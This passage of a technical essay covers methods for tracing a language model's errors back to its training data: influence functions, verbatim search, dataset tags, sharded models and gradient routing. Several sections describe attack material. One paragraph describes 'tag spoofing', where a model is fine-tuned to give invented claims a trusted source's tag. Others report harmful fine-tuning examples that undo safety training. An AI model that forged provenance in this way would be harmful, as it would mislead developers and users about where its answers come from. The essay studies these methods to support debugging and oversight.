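The version that takes less compute is much less accurate, but developers often don't need a separate explanation for each output. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose for 500 phrasings of the same question, its developers can average f over all of them and explain the average with a single exact pass.

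Developers could save more computation by combining MAGIC with a search of the checkpoints. If the model starts giving the wrong dose between steps 3,000 and 4,000 of fine-tuning, they can start from checkpoint 3,000 and differentiate through only the steps after it. This would rank the conversations in that stretch, but earlier conversations that made the model vulnerable would get no score.

### Searching for the same words

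Some tools look for training text that resembles a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's answer word for word. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The sorting lets a program find any phrase quickly, much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory.

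As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, OLMoTrace splits a model's answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data. It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. In an answer about Celine Dion, for example, it matched "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Finding the answer's words in the training data does not show that they caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain "the usual dose is 50 milligrams", nearly all about drugs for which it is true. The model may also have learned the wrong dose from a table or a paraphrase that shares no phrase with its answer. To show that the matching documents caused the failure, the developers would still have to remove them and retrain the model.

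Small changes in wording can also keep the search from ranking the true source first. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a variable name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the renamed variables broke the text into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

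A word-for-word search is fast and needs no gradients or checkpoints. It is useful for checking whether a model copied a passage. But it would have found the mistranslated examples behind Claude's Russian answers only if the model had repeated their words, and a model that has learned a general habit of switching languages can do so without repeating them.

### What influence functions estimate

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian H may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. Researchers therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small number λ to its diagonal, called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization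 with Influence Functions* (2023) did this too.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the modified formula computes. They identified five reasons why it differs from retraining:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula starts from the finished model.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
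- If training stopped early, much of the change after more training has nothing to do with z.
- The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
- The software only approximates H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Across most of their networks, the first three mattered far more than the last two. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. Starting from the finished parameters θˢ, it estimates the parameters that minimise

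(change in predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if we made it worse at a training example z and otherwise left it as it was. Bae and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of making that change and of retraining from scratch without z, using single examples from a dataset of handwritten digits. For a simple network, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining and 0.99 with the change that leaves the rest of the model's behavior alone. For a larger network, ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76.

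They argue that the modified question is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right if a person then checks the examples, but it is not good enough for deciding what caused the wrong dose. One conversation may have pushed the chatbot towards milligrams early in fine-tuning, and many others may then have reinforced the habit. Making the finished model forget that conversation would change almost nothing, although fine-tuning without it might have ended differently.

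Most of this objection does not apply to MAGIC, because it differentiates the training run that actually took place and does not require that run to have reached a minimum. Of the five differences, only the straight-line extrapolation remains.

### Similar examples and influential ones

Bae and colleagues worked with small networks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most negative results for language models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. They then took a harmful answer from a fine-tuned model and used four methods to look for the training example most responsible for it. Three of the methods were gradient-based, and the fourth, RepSim, looks for training examples whose hidden states resemble those of the answer. The table shows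 how often each method's top choice was one of the harmful examples.

| Mixture | Gradient-based methods, Llama-2 | RepSim, Llama-2 | Gradient-based methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 92.5–95% | 97.5% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% |
| 20 harmful, 60 harmless | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 7.5–35% | 98.3% |
| 20 harmful, 230 harmless | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 10–21.2% | 96% |

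When the model explained how to commit insider trading, one influence method attributed the answer to a training example about recycling paper, and two others attributed it to an explanation of linear regression. RepSim attributed it to instructions for stealing someone's identity.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that damping outweighs the rest of the Hessian in a large model, so the formula reduces to a plain comparison of gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian performed alike. A weaker explanation is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. They took as a sign of this that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance. But the influence formula also accounts for direction, by multiplying the change in parameters by its effect on the output, and two changes of equal size can have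 very different effects.

Their test also favours RepSim, because it counts a training example as influential if the example belongs to the same category as the output, and a search for similar examples will naturally find those. Park and colleagues instead measured success by retraining models. They found that similarity of hidden states often picks plausible examples but could not predict how the retrained models would behave. They note that two pictures can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other.

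Both results can be true. A similarity search can find likely causes with little compute when a failure looks like its cause, as harmful answers look like harmful training examples. It will do worse when they look different. In the earlier case where a filter deleted every reference answer in micrograms, the cause was missing examples, and no method that ranks the remaining ones can identify them directly. An influence method might still show that the answers in milligrams pushed the model toward the wrong dose.

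### Removing the suspects

Li and colleagues' experiment provides some of the evidence needed for debugging. Llama-2 complied with 90.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and with 0.48% after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone. The harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the failure. But the researchers already knew which examples were harmful, and they did not retrain the model without the examples that a method had flagged.

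Doing so might not have worked. In the mixture with 230 harmless examples, the example RepSim ranked first was nearly always harmful, but its top 20 included only about half of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and about a sixth for Mistral. Deleting those 20 would have left between 10 and 17 harmful examples in the data. Since 20 were enough to undo the model's safety training, the remaining ones might also do considerable damage.

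Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method had selected. RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence methods' did on two of three tasks, and there was little difference on the third. The selected examples were therefore useful for learning the task, but without them the model might still have learned it from other examples.

Chakarov and colleagues came closer to a repair. They introduced errors into 10% of the training labels, scored every example, and changed the labels of those with the highest scores. As they worked down the list, the classifiers' results on separate validation data improved steadily until the examples' scores fell below 0.28. Changing labels beyond that point made the results worse. This is what one would expect if high scores identify causes, but the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, whose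 failures are far easier to trace to training examples than a language model's.

Tracing a failure to particular examples is even harder in reinforcement learning. MAGIC assumes a fixed sequence of batches, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it later trains on. If the developers remove an early example, the model writes different answers from then on, and they can't differentiate directly through that change because sampled words are discrete. They could keep the recorded answers and rewards fixed and differentiate only through the updates. That would measure how each recorded answer changed the parameters, but it would miss how early answers influenced later ones. That influence may have been much of the problem with OpenAI's goblins.

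The chatbot's developers can already run the missing test for fine-tuning. They would remove the 200 highest-scoring conversations, fine-tune again from the same checkpoint, and check the dose, then do the same with 200 random conversations. If only the first removal corrects the dose, the flagged conversations caused the failure. If neither does, the cause may still lie in the data but be spread over thousands of conversations. Scores for whole sources, or source tags that the model learns to output, may then be more useful than a ranking of individual examples.

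## Can a model be trained to name the data source behind its output?

A source tag is a dataset label that a model learns to output with its answer. If tags were reliable, the chatbot's developers could repeat the question about the thyroid drug and read the tag to find out which dataset to inspect, without estimating the influence of each of 20,000 conversations. But a model could learn to output the right tag either by learning which dataset it got the dose from or just by learning what sort of conversation each dataset contains.

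### Citing documents from memory

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught a small language model to cite individual documents. They spread facts about invented people over 100,000 short documents, with each fact in exactly one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of the surnames in it, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

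The researchers first continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents with their identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and to follow each answer with the identifier of the document that supports it. They used only half of the documents for fine-tuning and tested whether the model could cite the other half.

The result depended on where the researchers placed the identifiers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of each document, the model learned to produce it after a whole document. A question contains only one of the document's facts, which was rarely enough for the model to produce the right identifier. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model cited the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. But repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80%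 and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. As a compromise, the researchers kept the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, which makes every answer longer.

The researchers also had to prevent the model from using earlier documents in the same training sequence as context, because it would otherwise link a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents. They also had to train the model on each document with its sentences in several different orders. Repeating a fact in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

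Since the identifiers contain pieces of surnames, the model might have guessed them from the name in the question. To check, Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten most likely identifiers across 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname. The two lists overlapped by only about 8% on average. They also tried random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, and the model still cited the right document 39.8% of the time. All the documents had the same subject and style, and random numbers contain no information about a document's contents, so the model must have learned which facts belonged to which document.

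Citing real documents was much harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents, and identified each document by its title. When they put the title after every fact, a 7-billion-parameter model got only 2.5% of its citations right, both for the scientific papers and for the fictional documents. Adding generated training text, with questions about a named document and questions whose answers cite several documents, raised this to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents, but the added text was seven times as long as the original documents.

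Repeating the original text more often didn't help the model identify the source after answering a question. In a test with only the fictional documents, repetition raised the share of documents that the model could identify from their full text from 27% to 74.6%, but the share it could identify after answering a question fell from 7.8% to 6%.

In the Wikipedia results, a correct citation supports the answer but may not name the source the model learned it from. A model that Huang and colleagues had taught to cite, but had not trained on documents paired with their titles, still got 20% of its Wikipedia citations right. It had learned many of the facts in its original pretraining, and the title of a Wikipedia article is often easy to guess. This hardly matters to someone checking a fact, but someone who wants to remove the cause of a failure needs to know which source the model learned from.

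### One tag for each dataset

*DebugLM*, by Mo, Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to debugging. It uses one tag for each whole dataset, so the model has far fewer sources to tell apart. Each tag is a single new token in the model's vocabulary. The model reports tags only when developers add another new token to the prompt, so ordinary users never see them.

The model trains on two versions of each example. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has the debug token in the prompt and the dataset's tag in the output. The total loss is

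L = L_std + β L_debug,

where L_std is the loss on the ordinary version, L_debug is the loss on the tagged version, and β sets how much the tagged version counts.

Suppose the chatbot's developers have a set of hospital conversations and another of pharmacy conversations. For a pharmacy conversation about headaches, L_std falls when the model gives the pharmacist's answer a higher probability. L_debug is computed with the debug token in the prompt, and it falls when the model gives a higher probability to the same answer and to the pharmacy tag.

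A further training objective teaches the model to refuse any request that it associates with a source the developer names in the prompt, and to answer other requests as usual. Blocking a source this way changes no parameters, so developers could do it within minutes of discovering a failure. It is a stopgap, though. If the chatbot's developers block the hospital conversations, the chatbot stops giving patients the wrong dose but doesn't give them the right one, and it may refuse many questions that it used to answer correctly.

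Mo and colleagues tested the design on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. They used four datasets for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good responses, and then a fifth for reinforcement learning. The five datasets were:

- TOFU, questions about invented authors
- ChatDoctor, conversations between patients and doctors
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions
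- BeaverTails, harmful requests and responses
- WMDP, multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

They compared the tags with several methods that use only the finished response. The best of these was a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data to predict the dataset from the response. The table shows how often each method was right, on average over the five datasets and in a later test with two sources.

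| Test | Tags, Llama | Classifier, Llama | Tags, Qwen | Classifier, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets | 95.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Two sources, ten samples | 99.6% | 95.8% | 99.8% | 94.5% |

The tags were therefore slightly less accurate than the classifier on the main test, but they don't require developers to run a second model. On 200 questions, Llama took 1.46 seconds to produce an answer with its tag, while an ordinary answer followed by the classifier took 1.56 seconds.

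Turning on the reporting with the debug token also changes the answers somewhat. Answers with and without the token scored about 86% to 88% on measures of overlap. Mo and colleagues describe the differences as minor variation in wording, but even a small change such as "µg" to "mg" multiplies a dose by 1,000. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose and developers repeat the question with the debug token, they might get the right dose and a tag that doesn't explain the original error. It would be safer to add the original wrong answer after the prompt and look at the probability the model gives each possible tag.

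### Testing two sources at once

The two-source test used 1,254 questions that each required information from two texts. The model had trained on the two texts separately, each with its own tag. It answered each question ten times, and the researchers counted a success if each tag appeared in at least one of the ten outputs.

This is a lenient standard. If the model gives the less likely tag a probability of 10%, the tag has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of appearing at least once in ten samples. At 30%, the chance rises to 97%. Other tags may also appear without penalty. The chatbot's developers would get a list of candidates from such a test and would still have to work out which ones to take seriously.

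The result also depended on how randomly the software picked tokens. Llama's success rate fell from 99.6% to 82.1% when the software almost always picked the most likely token. Even 82.1% is surprisingly high, because ten nearly identical outputs with one tag each should seldom contain two different tags.

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can avoid repeated sampling by reading the probability of every tag at the point where the model would output one, and keeping the tags above a chosen threshold. Mo and colleagues report observing that when a question needed two sources, most of the probability fell on the two correct tags, but they give no success rate.

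### Recognising the source or the subject

The five datasets differ so much in subject that a correct tag may reflect only the topic. A question about chest pain probably belongs to ChatDoctor, and one about an invented novelist to TOFU. The classifier identified the dataset in at least 98% of cases without access to the parameters of the model whose responses it sorted. An accuracy of 96% is therefore no evidence that the model can trace where it learned something.

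Mo and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by changing the format. They gave the ChatDoctor and TruthfulQA questions two answer options each and told the model to answer with a single letter. The tags remained mostly correct, while the methods that compare responses failed, scoring close to 0% on TruthfulQA. The researchers take this as decisive evidence that the model traces the origin of its knowledge.

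It seems to me much weaker evidence than that.

The other methods use only the response, which is now "A" or "B" and too short to identify a dataset. They probably attributed the letters to WMDP, whose answers are multiple-choice, which would explain why they did worse than random guessing. The tagged model also uses the question, and a question about thyroid medication is clearly medical regardless of the answer's format.

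In another test, the researchers replaced the single TOFU tag with 199 tags, one for each invented author, and the BeaverTails tag with 14 tags for different kinds of harm. The tags were again more accurate than the other methods. This shows that a model can handle a few hundred tags, but it may still be choosing them by subject, because a question that names the author reveals the tag.

A more convincing test would use sources that share a subject. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) does this in its audits, pairing ChatDoctor conversations from a medical website with others that ChatGPT generated, and Delaware court cases with Arizona ones. Such pairs still differ in style, so a model could recognise a source by how its doctors write.

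In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) remove more of these clues. They wrote 3,537 articles about things that don't exist and trained nine language models on them. For each article they also made "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that goes by topic will rank an anti-document highly even though it can't be the source of the answer. The best of eleven ordinary search methods placed a true source among its top ten suggestions for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model trained with anti-documents as counterexamples reached 52.2%. These figures don't predict how well the tags would do, because finding one article among thousands is harder than choosing among five datasets. But anti-documents would work for the tags too. Developers could give one tag to conversations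 that state a dose and another to copies without it.

Splitting one dataset at random into two halves with different tags would be simpler still. The halves would share subjects and style, so the model could only get the tag right by remembering which half contained a fact. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, which used random identifiers, suggests that a model can learn to do this to some extent.

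### Showing that the source was the cause

Even if a model passed such tests, that would show only that it can identify which dataset contains a fact. Showing that the dataset caused the behaviour requires retraining the model without it and checking whether the behaviour changes. Mo and colleagues report no such test, although it would have taken five more training runs per model, one for each dataset.

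The tags also don't cover anything that Llama and Qwen learned in their original pretraining. If Llama already knew the answer to a medical question, ChatDoctor may have contributed nothing to it, but the test still counts the ChatDoctor tag as correct.

A similar problem is easier to measure in systems that give a model documents to read along with the question. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changes a fact in a cited passage to test whether the model used that passage. If the answer doesn't change accordingly, the model probably answered from memory. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this was true of 8.2% of the claims the test could decide. The test can be wrong, since a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the edit. *ProvenAI* (2026) likewise distinguishes the documents a system nominally used from those its output was sensitive to. Making the equivalent edit to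 training data requires retraining the model, unless the developers have kept each source in its own parameters.

*OriginBlame* (2026), which tracks individual records through the preparation of training data, comes closest to a removal test. Its developers used the tracked records for unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it forgets chosen examples. They could still extract the knowledge afterwards, and they suggest that the model had absorbed it beyond the boundaries of single records. This was one run with one model and three authors, so it only hints that a correct record of the source may not lead to a repair.

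### Two datasets with the same wrong dose

Suppose 300 hospital conversations and 100 pharmacy conversations all give the same wrong dose, 50 milligrams, in similar words. L_debug trains the model to predict which dataset an example came from. The best prediction for this answer is 75% hospital and 25% pharmacy, each dataset's share of the matching examples. The most likely tag is "hospital", so the developers remove the hospital conversations. The table shows what they would find if either dataset alone were enough to teach the model the wrong dose.

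| Fine-tuned on | Dose | Most likely tag |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | Wrong | Hospital |
| Pharmacy only | Wrong | Pharmacy |
| Hospital only | Wrong | Hospital |
| Neither | Right | None |

The tag was correct, since the hospital conversations did teach the wrong dose, but removing them does not fix the error. The developers would find the pharmacy conversations from the retrained model's tag, but only after an extra fine-tuning run. If they had looked at the probabilities of all the tags, they could have suspected both datasets from the start.

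The outcome is worse if the model recognises only the topic. If only the 100 pharmacy conversations contain the wrong dose, and the hospital set has 900 conversations about thyroid problems that never mention a dose, the model will give the hospital tag a probability of 90%. The developers would then remove 900 harmless conversations and have little reason to suspect the pharmacy set. A tag's probability can't prove that a dataset caused the error or rule it out, but it can help developers decide which retraining experiment to run first.

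### Better answers with tags

In the two-source test, the tagged models did slightly better than ordinarily trained ones, although having to learn the tags as well might have made their answers worse. Llama answered 30.1% of the questions correctly with tags and 28.5% without, and Qwen 21.3% and 19.6%. Each difference is about 20 of the 1,254 questions and could easily be chance.

If the improvement is real, it most likely comes from extra training, since the tagged model trains on two versions of each answer and an ordinary model trains on only one. To separate the effect of the tags from that of repetition, researchers could train the untagged model on every example twice. They could also train a model with randomly assigned tags. If its answers improved as much as those of the correctly tagged model, the source information would not explain the improvement.

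Khalifa and colleagues saw a larger improvement. Their model answered 88.8% of questions correctly when each sentence had an identifier, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. They conjecture that the identifiers tied its answers more closely to the training data. Their experiment with random numbers as identifiers fits this conjecture poorly, because the model cited sources less accurately but answered more questions correctly (95.9%).

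On general tests, the tagged models did worse than the original models they started from.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, tagged | Qwen, original | Qwen, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 58.6% | 52.1% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 79.2% | 73.6% | 90.8% | 88.5% |

Mo and colleagues call the performance comparable. That is fair for Qwen but generous for Llama, which lost about six points on both tests. The tags may not have caused the loss, since fine-tuning on narrow material can lower scores by itself. A model fine-tuned on the same material without tags would have shown how much of the loss was due to the tags.

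### Limits of source tags

Developers have to decide on tags before training, because the method can't add them to a finished model. They also need to know where each example came from, so they still need careful records. Nobody has tested the method with millions of small, overlapping sources, though pretraining data are much closer to that than to five separate datasets. Mo and colleagues warn that with so many sources, the tags might interfere with one another or exceed what the model can store. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only selected sources, such as those known to be reliable, but a developer tracing a failure would be at least as interested in the unreliable ones.

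Someone could also falsify tags on purpose by fine-tuning a model to attach a trusted source's tag to invented information, which Mo and colleagues call tag spoofing. A chatbot could then state the wrong dose with a respected hospital's tag, and its developers could not detect the forgery from the tag alone.

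## Can what is learned from each data source be kept in its own part of the model?

A source tag can point the chatbot's developers to a suspicious dataset, but they still have to retrain the chatbot without that dataset to test the suspicion. They could skip the retraining if each dataset changed only its own set of parameters. They could then switch off the parameters trained on the hospital conversations, which would leave roughly the model they would have gotten by training without those conversations, and ask it for the dose within minutes.

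Most researchers who have built such models did so for reasons other than tracing failures, such as deleting personal data, respecting licences or withholding dangerous knowledge from some users. Their experiments still measure what matters for tracing, which is how much of a source's influence disappears when its part of the model is removed, and what else disappears with it.

### A separate model for each shard

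Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, take the most direct route and train several separate models. Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated), works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, so that each example is in only one of them.
2. Train one model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
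4. To answer a question, ask every model and take a majority vote.

If someone asks the company to delete an example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the example's slice was added. With ten equal shards, this takes at most a tenth of the original computation. Slicing reduces that by up to a third on average.

To trace a failure, developers can leave out one model's vote. The other models never trained on its shard, so their pooled answer is the same as if the whole system had been built without that data.

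How much the developers learn from this depends on how they divided the data. Suppose 50 of the chatbot's 20,000 fine-tuning conversations contain the wrong dose, and the developers divide the conversations at random into ten shards. Each shard gets about five of the 50, and the chance that a given shard gets none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If five are enough to teach a model the wrong dose, nearly all the models will vote for it, and no shard will stand out. If the developers instead make one shard for each source, and all 50 conversations come from the same source, one shard will contain them all.

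| How the developers divide the data | Bad conversations in each shard | Votes for "mg" | Votes for "mg" without one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 in each | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9, whichever model they leave out |
| By source | 50 in one, none in the others | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 without the model that learned the wrong dose |

With random shards, the developers would also have to retrain almost all ten models to make the repair. Bourtoule and colleagues make the same point about requests to delete data. Even a few requests can affect every shard if the people most likely to make them are spread evenly over the shards, but grouping these people together limits the retraining to a few models.

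The division by source does well in the table because the other nine models give the right dose and outvote the bad one. If only one source covers thyroid drugs, the other nine models will have no training data on them. Their votes may scatter, and the wrong dose could win. Leaving out the model that gave the wrong dose would then show where it came from, but wouldn't produce the right dose.

Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, using 20 shards lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on two simple classification tasks. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.87% of the photographs, and SISA scored 16.14 points lower on average. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting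 votes reduced the gap to 11.77 points.

Starting every model from the same pretrained model helped more. With ten shards, the accuracy gap on another image task was then less than 1 point when the right answer only had to be among the top five guesses, and about 4 points when it had to be the top guess. This would suit the chatbot, whose developers fine-tune a pretrained model anyway, but leaving out a vote can't test the effect of anything the models learned in the shared pretraining. The researchers tested only classifiers, and pooling the votes of ten language models is harder because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

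### Experts trained apart and joined later

A mixture-of-experts model avoids this voting problem by combining its parts inside each layer. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains an attention operation and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, and they normally train the experts and the router together on all the data.

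*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains the experts separately instead, so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward networks, places the copy alongside the original as a second expert, and trains only the copy and its part of the router, on 50 billion tokens of private data. The attention layers and the public expert stay frozen. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, the experts also work reasonably well together when the owners combine them.

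In the combined model, a layer turns its input x into

y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ is expert i, r(x)ᵢ is the router's score for it, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. The sum covers only the experts with the highest scores. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router, so deleting an expert and its row removes every parameter that its owner trained.

Shi and colleagues built a version with the public expert and seven others, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters and uses four experts per token. The table compares it with the public model alone and with specialist models, each trained further on only one of the seven sources.

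| Test | Public model | Specialist for that subject | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Developers would hope for this result when they switch off an expert they suspect of causing a failure.

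Training the experts separately can lower performance. In a smaller version with four sources, Shi and colleagues got an average score of 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data with about twice the computation. With equal computation, the joint model was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3. Full-size experts also take up a lot of memory. *FlexMoRE* (2026) tries to reduce memory use by replacing most of them with much smaller ones.

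The great advantage for tracing is that removing an expert gives almost exactly the model that would have been produced if its owner had not taken part. As in any removal test, though, a second source of the wrong dose, such as the public data, can hide the effect. Removing an expert also sends its tokens to other experts, and the new mixture could by itself change "mg" to "µg". The developers could check for this by removing a different expert and seeing whether the dose also changes.

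In an optional last step, Shi and colleagues tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. This weakens the separation slightly because it adjusts all the experts' rows together, so some of one source's influence on the others' rows could remain after its expert is removed.

### What happens after pretraining

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but many failures in deployed models seem to arise later. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a method called BAR. They separately train four experts for a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant and report scores that show what each expert adds.

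| Experts in the model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + Code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + Tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + Safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each expert improves its own subject most, and later experts hardly harm the earlier ones. But the mathematics expert also raised the safety score by 18 points and nearly doubled the score for code. Morrison and colleagues had mixed general examples into its fine-tuning data so that it wouldn't forget other skills, and those examples may explain much of the improvement. Someone who removed this expert and saw safety get worse might wrongly conclude that mathematics data make a model safer.

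Morrison and colleagues gave up strict separation, which is a more serious problem for tracing. When they kept the shared layers frozen throughout, as FlexOlmo does, the experts performed much worse. The researchers suspect that later training has to change broader behaviour, including how attention works and how the model handles new tokens. They therefore let fine-tuning change the layers that read and produce tokens, and let reinforcement learning change all the shared parameters. Each expert ended up with its own version of the shared parameters, and the researchers averaged these versions. The changes that mathematics training made to the attention layers remain in the average even after someone switches off the mathematics expert.

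### Choosing which parameters an example can change

Developers can also separate sources within a single training run. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, without changing how the model computes its predictions. Where the mask is 0, the gradient stops. Examples from a chosen source can thus update mainly the neurons that developers have reserved for it, which they can delete after training.

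If the labels were complete, filtering out the labelled examples would be simpler than routing. Cloud and colleagues found that routing can work better than filtering when some labels are missing. This is because the unlabelled examples also tend to train the reserved neurons, an effect they call absorption.

A model with two parameters shows how absorption could work. Let a be a shared parameter and b a reserved one, and let a + b measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the model has learned a wrong dose. Training on a bad conversation uses the loss ½(a + b − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5, which pushes the sum towards 1. Labelled conversations update only b, while unlabelled ones update both.

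| Step | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled conversation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labelled conversation | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled conversation | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Delete b | 0.125 | – | 0.125 |

b has already learned most of the dose by the time the model reaches the unlabelled conversation, so little is left for a to learn. If the developers had filtered out the two labelled conversations and trained a alone on the third, a would have risen to 0.5. This result depends on the order of the conversations. If the unlabelled one comes first, it raises both parameters to 0.5, and a stays at 0.5 after b is deleted.

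Cloud and colleagues saw something similar in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state, and that number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, they tried to remove stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

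Their largest language model, with 700 million parameters, had a more worrying side effect. They routed 20 words about virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Biology was affected more than web text only after a little more training, first on web text and then on two biology examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above for web text. This is a success for robust removal, which was the aim, but a problem for tracing, because a wrong dose could disappear simply because the model is broken, and the test now involves retraining.

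Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares towards either a diamond or a ghost. They often could not see which one it had reached. When they could, they sent the update to one of two experts, and afterwards they steered the agent by using only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of the squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The environment is very simple, and the researchers point out that the part of the model that is kept has to behave sensibly by itself, which it often won't.

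### Stricter masks and their side effects

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method to reduce such damage. In the original version, a mask can block the gradient on its way to earlier layers, while some shared weights still learn from the labelled text. The new version, selective gradient masking, calculates the whole gradient normally and then sets it to zero for all shared parameters. It also switches off the reserved parameters for some ordinary text during training, so the model learns to work without them.

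They tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. To simulate missing labels, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Larger models leaked less, but they only tested models with 8 million to 64 million parameters.

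Shilov and colleagues also mislabeled some English stories as Spanish. Whenever the labels missed some of the Spanish stories, masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did, and the advantage was largest when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. When the labels caught all of them, filtering worked just as well. Masking usually made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

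In a larger test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the model for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They expressed the side effects as how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

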